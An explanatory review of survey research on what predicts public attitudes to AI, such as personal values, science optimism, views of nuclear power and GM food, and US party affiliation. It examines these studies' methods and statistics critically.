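Using AI may still make people less concerned about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026. If use explained the whole 0.26-point gap in concern between users and non-users, that rise would lower average concern by 0.16 × 0.26, or about 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. An ordinary poll would not detect a change that small, and bad news about jobs could easily outweigh it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and only 7% expected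 it to increase them, a much gloomier outlook than Americans had about computers in 1999.

Familiarity may also increase hope and worry in the same people. Among those who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI, 44% were excited about it and 50% were *very* concerned. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 12% and 31%. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and in the case of GM food, such ratings were highest among strong supporters and strong opponents. The Quinnipiac results give little support to the idea that people worry about AI mainly because it is unfamiliar.

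## The 2021 survey that asked about AI and five other technologies

Asking the same people about AI and about earlier technologies is the most direct way to test the claim about the two neighbours. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did this in April and May 2021, about eighteen months before ChatGPT was released. They surveyed 3,524 American adults through Lucid Theorem, an online platform that fills quotas for age, gender, race and region. They also surveyed 425 students who were finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech.

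The other five technologies were GM food, nuclear power, coal-burning power plants, vaccines and synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms). Participants rated each on a five-point scale from "risks significantly outweigh benefits" to "benefits significantly outweigh risks".

Participants also responded to four statements on each of four values: individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and techno-skepticism. The first two values came from Kahan's worldview questionnaire. Risk aversion meant a general preference for playing safe in everyday life. The techno-skepticism statements included "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies". Participants responded to all these statements before the survey introduced AI, so that thinking about AI would not affect their answers.

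The AI part began with a short definition and some examples, such as diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and predicting what people will buy online. Participants then said whether AI would benefit them personally, whether it would benefit society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". The first two questions measure how participants evaluate AI, the third measures support for using it, and the last two are separate measures of support for regulating it.

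Participants also answered these five questions about six uses of AI: predictive policing, automating jobs, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised content and autonomous weapons. Before answering, they read two sentences on the possible benefits and harms of each use. Each adult in the public sample saw three of the uses, and the students saw all six.

### How the model works

O’Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the public's answers with a *structural equation model*, which combines two kinds of equation. One kind treats a value as a hidden quantity that shows up, with some noise, in several answers:

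answer to one statement = loading × value + noise

The loading is how strongly that statement reflects the value. Someone who agrees that technology is dangerous may have misread the statement, but probably didn't misread all four techno-skepticism statements in the same direction. The model estimates the value from what the four answers have in common, which removes much of the noise.

The other kind of equation links the values to opinions about AI:

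perceived benefit = demographics + values + unexplained part

support = perceived benefit + demographics + values + unexplained part

Each predictor on the right-hand side of an equation has its own coefficient. The demographics include political orientation. A computer searches for the loadings and coefficients that make the correlations implied by the equations match those in the data as closely as possible. The model assumes that values influence opinions about AI, and that perceived benefit influences support, but not the reverse.

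To find out how much the values matter, the researchers removed all 20 paths from values to opinions (four values times five opinions) and refitted the model. The fit fell from 0.90 to 0.82 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. In a third version, they removed only the paths from perceived benefit to support. The table gives the *R²* for each opinion in all three versions.

| Opinion about AI | Without paths from values | Full model | Without paths from perceived benefit |
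|---|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| It will benefit society | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| It should be used | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| It should be carefully managed | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| The government should regulate it | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

### What the four values add

Adding the four values at least doubles the share of variance that the model explains for every opinion except support for use. With the values included, guesses about whether a person is above or below the median would be right 67% of the time instead of 61% for perceived social benefit, and 65% instead of 59% for support for regulation. Guesses based on actual questionnaire scores would be slightly less accurate, because the model's estimates assume that the four values are measured without noise.

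Values affect support for use, and much of their influence passes through perceived benefit. Techno-skeptics expect less from AI, and people who expect less from AI are less willing to see it used. Because the model already includes perceived benefit, adding values such as techno-skepticism raises *R²* only from 0.46 to 0.47.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a value correlates at 0.3 with perceived benefit, and that with every measure on a standard scale,

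support for use = 0.6 × perceived benefit + 0.15 × value + unexplained part

The value has a direct effect of 0.15 on support and an indirect effect of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 through perceived benefit. By itself, it would correlate with support at 0.33 and explain 11% of the variance. But perceived benefit alone explains 42%, and adding the value raises this only to 44%. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues similarly found that about half of the total effect of values and demographics on support for use was direct and half went through perceived benefit.

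Perceived benefit has much less to do with views on regulation. Removing its paths lowers *R²* for government regulation only from 0.20 to 0.19. Older and more conservative respondents were more hesitant about using AI but also less supportive of government regulation. City dwellers and people with higher incomes tended to support both use and regulation. The researchers suggest that people's views on regulating AI mostly reflect their views on regulation in general. An attitude toward an earlier technology could therefore predict whether someone likes AI without predicting whether they want a law to restrict it.

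The figures for support for use need particular caution. The researchers report a "residual variance" of −0.16 for this opinion and advise care in interpreting its *R²*. Taken literally, the number is impossible, because a variance can't be negative and an unexplained share of −0.16 would put *R²* at 1.16 instead of 0.47. The figure comes in a note to a sentence about the differences between observed correlations and those the model implies, so it probably means that the model overstates how much support for use varies from person to person.

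The table's last column contains another warning sign. Removing predictors from an ordinary regression can't raise *R²*, but removing the paths from perceived benefit raised the *R²* for support for use from 0.47 to 0.77. The likely reason is that people who expect AI to be beneficial usually also want it used. Without a path between the two opinions, the model can reproduce this link only by making values and demographics strong predictors of both. That would also explain why *R²* for the two benefit questions doubled. The 0.77 therefore probably comes from a badly specified model, and doesn't mean that values and demographics explain three-quarters of the differences in support.

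The gains from adding values are more trustworthy, but some of them may come from overlapping questions. A person who agrees with the techno-skepticism statement "I am worried about where all this technology is leading" may already be thinking of AI. Because the comparison adds all four values at once, techno-skepticism could account for most of the gains and worldview for little. The survey also measures political orientation with a single question, so the analysis may attribute some of the influence of politics to the values, as in Westfall and Yarkoni's ice cream example.

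### Why egalitarians might have favoured AI

Individualists tended to support AI and techno-skeptics tended to oppose it, as earlier research on other technologies would suggest. Egalitarians expected more personal benefit from AI than other people did and were more supportive of using it, although in most earlier studies they were more doubtful than others about new technologies. Risk-averse people were also more supportive.

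O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may see automated systems as a way to weaken unfair hierarchies. An egalitarian might expect software that ranks job applicants to be less biased than a manager who hires people like himself. If so, egalitarians' support should shrink as they learn that automated decisions can be biased too. The researchers cite evidence that people think less of a system's performance once they know about such problems.

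Autonomous weapons don't fit this explanation well, since they don't obviously make society more equal. Yet more egalitarian members of the public tended to support them more. The researchers think the description participants read, which mentioned putting fewer service members in danger, may have persuaded some people. Among the students, those who were more egalitarian tended to support the weapons less.

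Answering habits could account for part of the result. Kahan's short questionnaire balances statements from opposite ends of each scale, but it was unreliable in two small pilot surveys, so the researchers kept only the statements favouring individualism or egalitarianism. People who agree with almost anything would score high on both, and might also agree that AI should be used.

Responses on individualism and egalitarianism support this suspicion. The two values should be negatively correlated, and they were strongly so among the students but much less so among the public. When the researchers left out inattentive respondents, about a quarter of the public sample, the correlation moved much closer to the students', but the results as a whole changed little. A habit of agreeing also can't explain why agreement with the techno-skepticism statements went with *less* support for AI. It may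 have inflated the link with egalitarianism, but it probably didn't produce every unexpected result.

Alternatively, the reversal may come from considering all four values together. The coefficient for egalitarianism compares people who are equally techno-skeptical. But one of the techno-skepticism statements is that new technologies are more about profit than improving lives, which is close to the reason cultural theory gives for egalitarian doubts. Controlling for techno-skepticism may therefore remove the main reason egalitarians would dislike AI. The researchers acknowledge that worldview could itself cause both techno-skepticism and risk aversion.

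The arithmetic is easiest to follow for risk aversion. Suppose it correlates at 0.5 with techno-skepticism, and that support for AI correlates at −0.1 with risk aversion and at −0.4 with techno-skepticism. In a model that includes both, the coefficient for risk aversion is

(−0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = 0.13

In this example, risk-averse people are slightly less supportive of AI than other people (−0.1), but more supportive than others with the same level of techno-skepticism (0.13). The model gives the second figure, but a campaigner who wanted to know what a typical risk-averse person thinks would need the first.

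Politics could also be involved, because egalitarians are often liberals, and liberals in this survey tended to see more benefit in AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) likewise links favourable views of AI to openness to immigration and support for universal access to contraception, but finds that such links differ between settings and do not define a single group of AI supporters.

The reversal also may not have lasted, because in 2021 most Americans had heard little argument about AI and its cultural meaning could still change. Kahan's hypothesis concerns combinations of values, such as being both hierarchical and individualistic, while this model treats each value separately. The survey is therefore good evidence that worldview does not affect every technology in the same way, but weaker evidence that egalitarians as a group liked AI.

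### Students and the public

The students were much keener on AI than the public. On five-point scales, they scored 1.17 points higher on support for use, 1.04 higher on personal benefit and 0.82 higher on benefit to society. Almost no students opposed using AI. Yet average support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points between the two groups, which could easily be chance. Students were 0.28 points more supportive of "careful management", perhaps because they wanted someone other than the government to do it. The researchers cite an earlier survey in which AI experts, unlike the public, trusted scientific and international organisations more than their own government to manage AI.

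Students and the public supported regulation at similar levels on average, but students were much more likely to want the government to regulate predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Students overwhelmingly supported AI in self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and the automation of work, but were wary of it in policing, weapons and recommendation systems. The public's average support was much the same for every use.

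Later research found a similar combination of opinions. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults and a separate survey of experts. It reports that the two groups differ widely in their enthusiasm for AI, but both worry that regulation will not go far enough.

Comparing the students with the public doesn't establish that technical training makes people like AI without changing their views on regulation, because the two groups differed in many other ways. Among the students, 81% were men, compared with 49% of the public, and 97% did mainly analytical work, compared with 25%. The students were also younger, richer, better educated and more liberal, and they had chosen to take an AI course. Their values differed too, and the table gives those differences in standardised units.

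| Value | Students compared with the public | Link with support for using AI | Expected effect on students' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.53 lower | Positive | Lower |
| Egalitarianism | 0.26 higher | Positive | Higher |
| Risk aversion | 0.27 lower | Positive | Lower |
| Techno-skepticism | 0.51 lower | Negative | Higher |

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that traits like these may explain the students' enthusiasm better than professional self-interest does, because the students mostly had the traits that predict support for AI. The students did differ in that direction on most of the demographic traits, but on only two of the four values. If all four values had equally strong effects, the differences would almost cancel out (0.26 + 0.51 − 0.53 − 0.27 = −0.03), and values would explain very little of the 1.17-point gap. They would explain more only if techno-skepticism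 had a much stronger effect than the others.

The researchers also argue against self-interest as an explanation by pointing to recommendation systems, which are a large source of profit for the AI industry. Students were 0.16 points less likely than the public to consider these systems good for society. This is a weak test, because only 12% of the students worked directly in AI, and most of those presumably didn't build recommendation systems.

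Even the agreement on regulation may be partly a coincidence. Among the public, younger and more liberal people were more likely to support government regulation. The students were younger and more liberal than the public, so they would be expected to support it more, but they didn't. Their training, their work in the technology industry or some other characteristic may have offset the effect of age and politics. The student sample was too small for the full model, which might have helped separate these influences. A better way to isolate the effect of training would be to survey students before and after an AI course and compare them with similar students who did not take it.

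### From views of five technologies to views of AI

The survey collected the data needed to test whether people's views of nuclear power or vaccines predict their views of AI. But the main text of the paper does not report how the two are correlated, and the structural equation model leaves out the five earlier technologies. Those technologies appear only in an exploratory analysis that relates the four values to opinions on each technology and each use of AI. The paper therefore addresses the old accusation only indirectly, through values that could influence both opinions.

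Traits like these may link two opinions only weakly, as conspiracy mentality did for vaccines and AI. If several unrelated traits are the only connection, the products for each trait add up:

*r*(nuclear, AI) = sum over traits of *r*(trait, nuclear) × *r*(trait, AI)

Suppose, for illustration, that techno-skepticism correlates at −0.4 with support for both nuclear power and AI, while egalitarianism correlates at −0.2 with support for nuclear power and +0.2 with support for AI. Techno-skepticism adds 0.16 to the correlation between support for the two technologies and egalitarianism subtracts 0.04, leaving a correlation of 0.12. With that correlation, 54% of people would be on the same side of the median for both technologies. If egalitarians had opposed AI as much as they opposed nuclear power, the correlation would be 0.20 and the share would be 56%. A trait can therefore predict opinions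 on each technology fairly well without making one opinion a good predictor of the other.

A direct test would add the five technology ratings to a model that already includes the four values and demographics. If the model's predictions clearly improved, that would point to something more specific than general unease about technology.

With 3,524 people, the margin of error for a correlation would be about 0.03 in either direction. Measurement noise would be a bigger problem, because the survey has only one rating for each earlier technology, and that noise can make a strong link look weak.

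The online sample could also distort the result. Lucid's quotas make participants resemble the adult population in age, gender, race and region, but not in how comfortable they are with technology. People who strongly dislike computers are probably scarce among those who fill in online surveys for pay, yet they would show most clearly whether discomfort with older technologies carries over to AI.

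The age of the data may matter more. The definition participants read described AI that sorted photos, blocked spam and helped run factories, and almost no participants could have used a chatbot like ChatGPT. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. The links between values and opinions could have survived this change, but we can't assume they did.

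The 2021 survey also had no questions about catastrophe. Zhang and Dafoe's earlier American survey did cover large-scale harm, and Appendix C of their report lists the public's ratings of 15 global risks. On average, people put the likelihood of "harmful consequences" at 45% for both AI and synthetic biology, the two lowest figures on the list. Average impact ratings were also almost identical, at 2.29 for AI and 2.33 for synthetic biology, compared with 3.04 for weapons of mass destruction. But these averages don't show whether the same people worried about both technologies.

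The 2021 survey also didn't ask whether AI development should slow down. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that did ask about slowing AI development and banning some advanced AI. However, it tested trust and perceived risk as predictors, not views of earlier technologies. The techno-skepticism statement that technology has become "unmanageable" sounds close to a fear of losing control of AI, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues could link it only to opinions about the benefits, use and regulation of AI.

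## General views of science as predictors of AI attitudes

*Science optimism* is the belief that science and technology have made the world better, and someone who holds it has reason to expect AI to do the same. It is broader than the techno-skepticism that was associated with lower support for AI in the 2021 American survey, because it covers antibiotics and fertiliser as well as new gadgets. It could also explain a link between people's views of old and new technologies, since a person who credits science with progress might welcome reactors, vaccines and chatbots for the same reason. But it can only explain that link if it predicts views of AI fairly strongly.

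### Spirituality, nature and faith in science

Doubts about climate change, vaccines and GM food come largely from different sources. In *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (2023), Većkalov, van Stekelenburg and colleagues looked for the sources of doubts about three newer fields: AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing. They surveyed 614 people in the Netherlands, in two groups. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where some of the team worked, lists political ideology, religiosity, spirituality, aversion to tampering with nature, trust in science, conspiracy beliefs and knowledge as possible predictors.

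When the researchers tested the worldview measures together, spirituality was a key predictor of scepticism about all three fields. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes this spirituality as New Age or post-Christian, and dismissive of religious and scientific authorities. Religiosity consistently predicted scepticism only about gene editing, and political ideology had no influence. Spiritual people tended to trust science less, and lower faith in science helped explain the results for both spirituality and religiosity.

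Aversion to tampering with nature also predicted scepticism about all three fields, even though AI doesn't alter plants or animals. This is some of the best evidence that the objection to GM food as "playing God" could extend to AI.

*Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*, an editorial on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, describes a similar finding from a survey of nearly 5,000 US adults. Acceptance of evolution and moral commitments to promoting health predicted support for genomic medicine better than party, education or general trust in institutions did. In both studies, specific beliefs were more informative than a broad political label.

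The Dutch samples were too small to show precisely how strong these links are. If the two groups were about equal in size, a correlation would need to be roughly 0.11 to be statistically significant in either one. A predictor that is significant in both groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be weak. Politics could also have had an influence too small for the study to detect.

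### The leading predictor in 24 countries

A much larger study, *Conditional Values* by Sam Flanders and Melati Nungsari of the Asia School of Business in Kuala Lumpur, gives a better idea of how strong the relationship is. It uses provisional data from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, covering 40,960 people in 24 countries where fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025. Respondents said whether AI is good or bad for humanity, a measure of AI evaluation. About 12% had never heard of AI, and others gave no opinion. Among the remaining 33,803 people, 57% called AI good.

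Survey questions that make people choose between good and bad don't capture mixed feelings, which are common. In spring 2025, a median of 42% of adults across 25 countries were equally concerned and excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center figures in The Living Library's *How People Around the World View AI*.

The World Values Survey measures science optimism with one question, on whether science and technology make the world better or worse. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Public Face of Science Across the World* describes a question of this kind with a ten-point scale from "a lot worse off" to "a lot better off".

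Flanders and Nungsari gave a machine-learning program 287 items of information about each person, none of them about AI or the person's country. The program builds a long series of small decision trees. One tree might divide people by science optimism and then by education, and the next tree corrects some of the errors that remain. The researchers then tested the finished model on people whose answers had played no part in building it. They also rebuilt the model without certain items, with these results:

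| Information in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| All items | 0.769 |
| All items except the science optimism question | 0.747 |
| All items except those about science and technology | 0.746 |
| All items, but without comparing people with others in their country | 0.760 |

Science optimism was the strongest predictor by a wide margin when Flanders and Nungsari calculated how far each answer moved the model's predictions. They also built separate models for each country, repeating this ten times with different random splits of the data. Science optimism ranked among the ten most important items at least once in every country. It did so in at least half of the runs in 20 countries, compared with five countries for gender, the next most consistent item.

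Yet removing the question lowers the AUC by only 0.022, about 8% of the full model's advantage over guessing.

Both results can be true because other answers contain some of the same information. People who think science improves the world may also be better educated or more willing to leave decisions to experts, and the model can use those answers instead. Removing the question therefore measures only what it adds to the other answers, which is less than it could predict on its own.

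Most of the other useful predictors were only loosely connected with technology. Favourable views of AI were more common among people who had a university education, were willing to let experts make decisions, or trusted other people. They were also more common among people who used email or had confidence in social media, which fits the idea that attitudes to related technologies are correlated. But people who had more confidence in their government than their compatriots did could be *less* likely to call AI good, once the model adjusted for their other answers. General trust in institutions is therefore too broad to explain who likes AI.

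The questionnaire may also have produced part of the link with science optimism. By 2024, many people would have thought of AI when they heard "science and technology." The two questions are also numbered 118 and 121, so respondents probably answered them within minutes of each other, and a wish to seem consistent could have influenced the second answer. Flanders and Nungsari argue that the two judgments are distinct, because AI raises its own concerns about surveillance, jobs and machines that act independently. They are right, but the judgments would still overlap somewhat. Asking people about science optimism years before asking them about AI would be a better test.

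### Where the link is strong and where it disappears

In a separate analysis, Flanders and Nungsari sorted the countries into three groups by their people's values, leaving out opinions on AI. They then estimated how science optimism related to those opinions within each group, holding ten other value measures constant. The table's last column gives the average change in the chance of calling AI good for each *standard deviation* of science optimism, which is a typical distance between a person's answer and their country's average.

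| Group | Countries | Call AI good, among those with a view | Change with science optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | +14.3 points |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | +8.0 points |
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | Uncertain |

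These estimates give a rough idea of how well science optimism would predict views of AI by itself. The model is logistic, which means that each standard deviation of science optimism adds a fixed amount *b* to the logarithm of the odds of calling AI good. If each person's good-or-bad answer comes from an underlying leaning that varies continuously, the correlation between that leaning and science optimism is

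*r* = *b* / √(*b*² + π²/3)

The value of *b* is 0.748 in the secular countries and 0.364 in the mixed group, which gives correlations of 0.38 and 0.20. If both attitudes are normally distributed, these correlations correspond to AUCs of about 0.67 and 0.59. Even in the secular countries, where the link is strongest, only about 62% of people would fall on the same side of the median for both attitudes. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because *b* leaves out anything that science optimism shares with the other ten measures.

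In the four religious-traditional countries, the estimate was slightly negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the link could be absent there or the data could be too thin to detect it. Many people in these countries, particularly Indonesia and Egypt, had not heard of AI, so the analysis leaves out a larger share of the population than it does elsewhere, and probably a less educated one.

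Flanders and Nungsari also tested whether the wider pattern of predictors holds in new countries. They built a model from 23 countries, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every country. The average AUC was 0.654, and in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was below 0.55, which is close to guessing. Models built separately within each country averaged 0.731, even though each had only a small fraction of the data. The predictors that distinguish supporters of AI from critics in Canada or Kenya are therefore a poor guide to who supports it in Egypt.

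Broad types of people predict AI attitudes even less well. The researchers sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, again without using opinions on AI. The share calling AI good ranged from 49% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62% among "secular private-choice individualists". Religious profiles were not consistently less positive than secular ones. Three other largely religious profiles scored 60–61%, while the most cosmopolitan and liberal secular profile scored only 54%.

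All eleven profiles together explained 0.7% of the variance, so a typical profile's average was only about 4 percentage points from the overall figure. In ten of the eleven profiles, a majority called AI good. Guessing the majority view of each person's profile would therefore be right for only two more people per thousand than guessing that everyone thought AI was good. The exact profiles depend on technical choices, but alternative versions that gave every country equal weight still explained only about 1% of the variance.

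Science optimism also does little to link attitudes toward earlier technologies with attitudes toward AI. In Britain, approval of GM food correlated at only about 0.19 with favourable answers to general statements about genetic science. If it correlates equally weakly with science optimism, and science optimism correlates at 0.38 with views of AI, then science optimism alone would produce a correlation of 0.19 × 0.38 = 0.07 between views of GM food and views of AI. Only 52% of people would then fall on the same side of the median for both, compared with 50% by chance. The two views could still be more closely related for other reasons, such as a shared aversion to tampering with nature.

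### Asking the world about several technologies

In some international surveys, the same people answered questions about AI and earlier technologies. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019), a British safety charity, commissioned interviews with 150,000 people in 142 countries for the World Risk Poll. Interviewers asked whether each of three technologies, including AI, would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years". The questionnaire described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions".

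| Technology | Mostly help | Mostly harm | No opinion or other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Nuclear power for electricity | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| GM food | 21% | 48% | 31% |

Nearly equal shares of people expected AI (41%) and nuclear power (40%) to help, but this doesn't mean the same people gave the same answer about both. The 41% could include nearly all of the 40%, or fewer than half of them.

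Regional attitudes toward AI differ widely from those toward GM food. In Eastern Asia, 17% of people expected GM food mostly to help and 50% expected it mostly to harm. Yet people there were by far the most optimistic about AI, with 57% expecting it mostly to help and 13% expecting it mostly to harm in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022). Eastern Africa was the only region where more people expected GM food to help (43%) than to harm (35%), but in 2021 more people there expected AI to harm than to help.

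Local circumstances explain some of this. Across 108 countries, approval of GM food was higher where more people struggled to afford food and shelter, with a correlation of 0.56. A Kenyan who has seen a harvest fail has a reason to welcome new crops, but that reason doesn't apply to AI.

Pew Research Center's *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics* reports on the 20-economy survey that Rice and Wu analysed, which also covered childhood vaccines and GM food. A median of 53% said AI had mostly been good for society, but only 13% said GM food was safe to eat and 48% said it was unsafe. In Japan, 65% approved of AI, but only 31% thought childhood vaccines carried little or no risk of side effects. The French were doubtful about both AI and vaccines. No simple ranking of countries from trusting to fearful fits all three technologies.

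According to Pew Research Center, no single background characteristic connects people's views on AI, GM food and vaccines. Women were often more negative than men about both AI and GM food. Political ideology was related to views of vaccines in several countries, but not much to views of AI or GM food. People who had taken more science courses were more likely to accept GM food. Among well-educated Dutch people, 50% of those with at least three science courses considered it safe, compared with 27% of those with fewer. But among people with similar levels of education, science courses made little difference to views of AI.

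Results can also depend on whether people without an opinion are counted. Approval of AI in India is 85% in Rice and Wu's analysis, which excludes them, but 67% when they are included, below Singapore and South Korea.

This may help to explain conflicting findings on religion. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 32% of people who called religion important in their daily lives expected AI mostly to help, compared with 48% of others. Yet the religious-traditional countries had the highest approval of AI in the World Values Survey. The World Risk Poll percentages include the 30% of people with no view on AI, while the World Values Survey percentages exclude such people. Also, one survey's question is about "people in this country" and the other's is about humanity.

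### Why country averages mislead

Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that countries with less trust in scientists were more likely to expect harm from AI, under the heading "Sceptical about science, sceptical about AI". This finding compares countries, so it doesn't establish that the individuals who distrust scientists are the ones who distrust AI. Neither Pew's account nor the World Risk Poll's headline findings include a correlation between a person's views of AI and the same person's views of vaccines, GM food or nuclear power.

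Attitudes toward two technologies can be correlated across countries without being correlated within them. Suppose 80% of people in one country like nuclear power and 80% like AI, while both figures are 40% in another country of the same size. Suppose also that within each country, people who like nuclear power are no more likely than others to like AI. The country averages are perfectly correlated, and pooling everyone gives a correlation of 0.17 between individuals' opinions, which comes entirely from the difference between the countries.

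Science optimism and approval of AI can also be related in opposite ways across countries and among individuals within them. In *Conditional Values*, the religious-traditional countries had the lowest average science optimism and the highest approval of AI, but within the other 20 countries, people who were more optimistic about science were more likely to approve of AI.

The World Risk Poll could provide the missing correlations. The same people answered its 2019 questions about AI, nuclear power and GM food, and the data are freely available. Researchers would need to calculate the correlations within each country and check how much they reflect people who answer "mostly harm" to everything. Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology*, a survey for the European Union, covers both general attitudes to science and the use of AI in scientific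 research, so it could show whether science optimism predicts support for that use.

### AI in human jobs

AI may also differ from earlier technologies in a way that weakens any link between attitudes toward them and attitudes toward AI. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024), in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, argue that, unlike nuclear power, GM food or 5G networks, AI can take over roles that only people used to fill. People therefore judge it partly as they would judge a person, and may well ask, for example, whether an AI doctor is sincere.

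To test this, the researchers surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about six occupations: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much warmth, fairness, intelligence and five other traits a good member of each occupation should have. They then rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential", and how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

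For every participant and job, Dong and colleagues counted the traits on which AI's potential met or exceeded what the job required. Each additional match was associated with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale. The large sample made this link statistically very clear, but it explained only 0.4% of the variance in individual fear (a correlation of about 0.06). When the researchers instead used averages for each job in each country, matches explained 40% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.63).

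Averaging has this effect because it cancels out most of the differences between individuals, including personal experience, temperament and how they use a 100-point scale. Much of the 40% also came from differences between jobs. When the researchers accounted for some jobs arousing more fear than others everywhere, the figure fell to 15%. The same theory can therefore seem to predict group averages well but be almost useless for predicting how afraid one person is. A country-level link between trust in scientists and approval of AI might have the same limitation.

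This weakens the claim that a mismatch of human traits explains why some people fear AI more than others. Dong and colleagues also did not measure trust in science or ask about nuclear power or GM food, so they could not test whether fear of AI has different sources from fear of those technologies.

The results for the six jobs are more persuasive. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, while AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. A person's opinion of nuclear power is the same whichever job an interviewer asks about, so it can't explain why that person is more afraid of an AI judge than of an AI journalist. At most, it could help predict how afraid they are of AI in general. The same problem arises outside the workplace. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 39% of people expected AI mostly to help their country, but only 27% would feel safe in a car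 without a human driver.

People can also approve of AI in general and still fear it in particular roles. India was among the three countries with the greatest fear of AI in these jobs, alongside Saudi Arabia and the United States, although two-thirds of Indians had told Pew that AI was good for society. These job ratings don't measure fear of catastrophe either. Someone might object to an AI judge because they think it lacks mercy, without ever having considered whether AI could escape human control.

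## Party and ideology in American opinion on AI

Party barely predicts Americans' views of GM food, but it now predicts their views of vaccines fairly well. Pollsters have begun to ask directly about human extinction, loss of control and the pace of AI development, and many break down the answers by party. Their results appear to conflict, because the gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from almost nothing to 24 percentage points.

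### Two polls that seem to disagree

In October 2025, a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 American adults. Their report, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society, and called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". Eleven months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

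The answer scales explain little of the difference between the Wisconsin and YouGov results, except possibly at the top of the Wisconsin scale. The Wisconsin figures combine the top three of five answers, including the middle one, "somewhat risky", which 37% of people chose. A category that broad can hide differences in how strongly people feel. But the parties still match if we count only the top two answers, which 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose. That threshold is about as demanding as YouGov's "very serious", since a little under half of people met each one. The published party figures merge the top two answers, so they would not reveal a gap confined to the highest one, which 20% of people chose.

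The wording probably matters more. Before rating how risky AI would be for society, the Wisconsin participants read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps and music recommendations. Someone can expect a useful tool to cause some trouble without thinking it serious. By September 2026, the phrase "AI risks" had also taken on a more alarming meaning. Quinnipiac University introduced a poll that month by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

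YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports responses to the same question in 2023 and 2026, which isolates the effect of the date from that of wording. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. In 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Liberals went from being 3 points less likely than conservatives to be concerned to 17 points more likely, so a real change in opinion probably explains much of the disagreement between the two polls. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from wording.

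### Which questions divide the parties

Other polls cover more specific opinions. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from the same month. In June 2026 the communications firm Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters to select every concern about AI they shared. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) draws on two surveys of several thousand adults. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of that party.

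In the table, a positive gap means that more Democrats than Republicans held the opinion.

| Opinion | Source and date of survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | +7 |
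| AI will be risky for society (top two answers) | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | +2 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Concerned about humans losing control of powerful AI | Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | 44% | 50% | −6 |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | −18 |

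The 6-point gap on losing control could be due to chance, since a difference between two groups of about 450 people has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points. The 7-point gap on safety is close to that margin, but the gaps of 18 points or more are too large to be due to chance.

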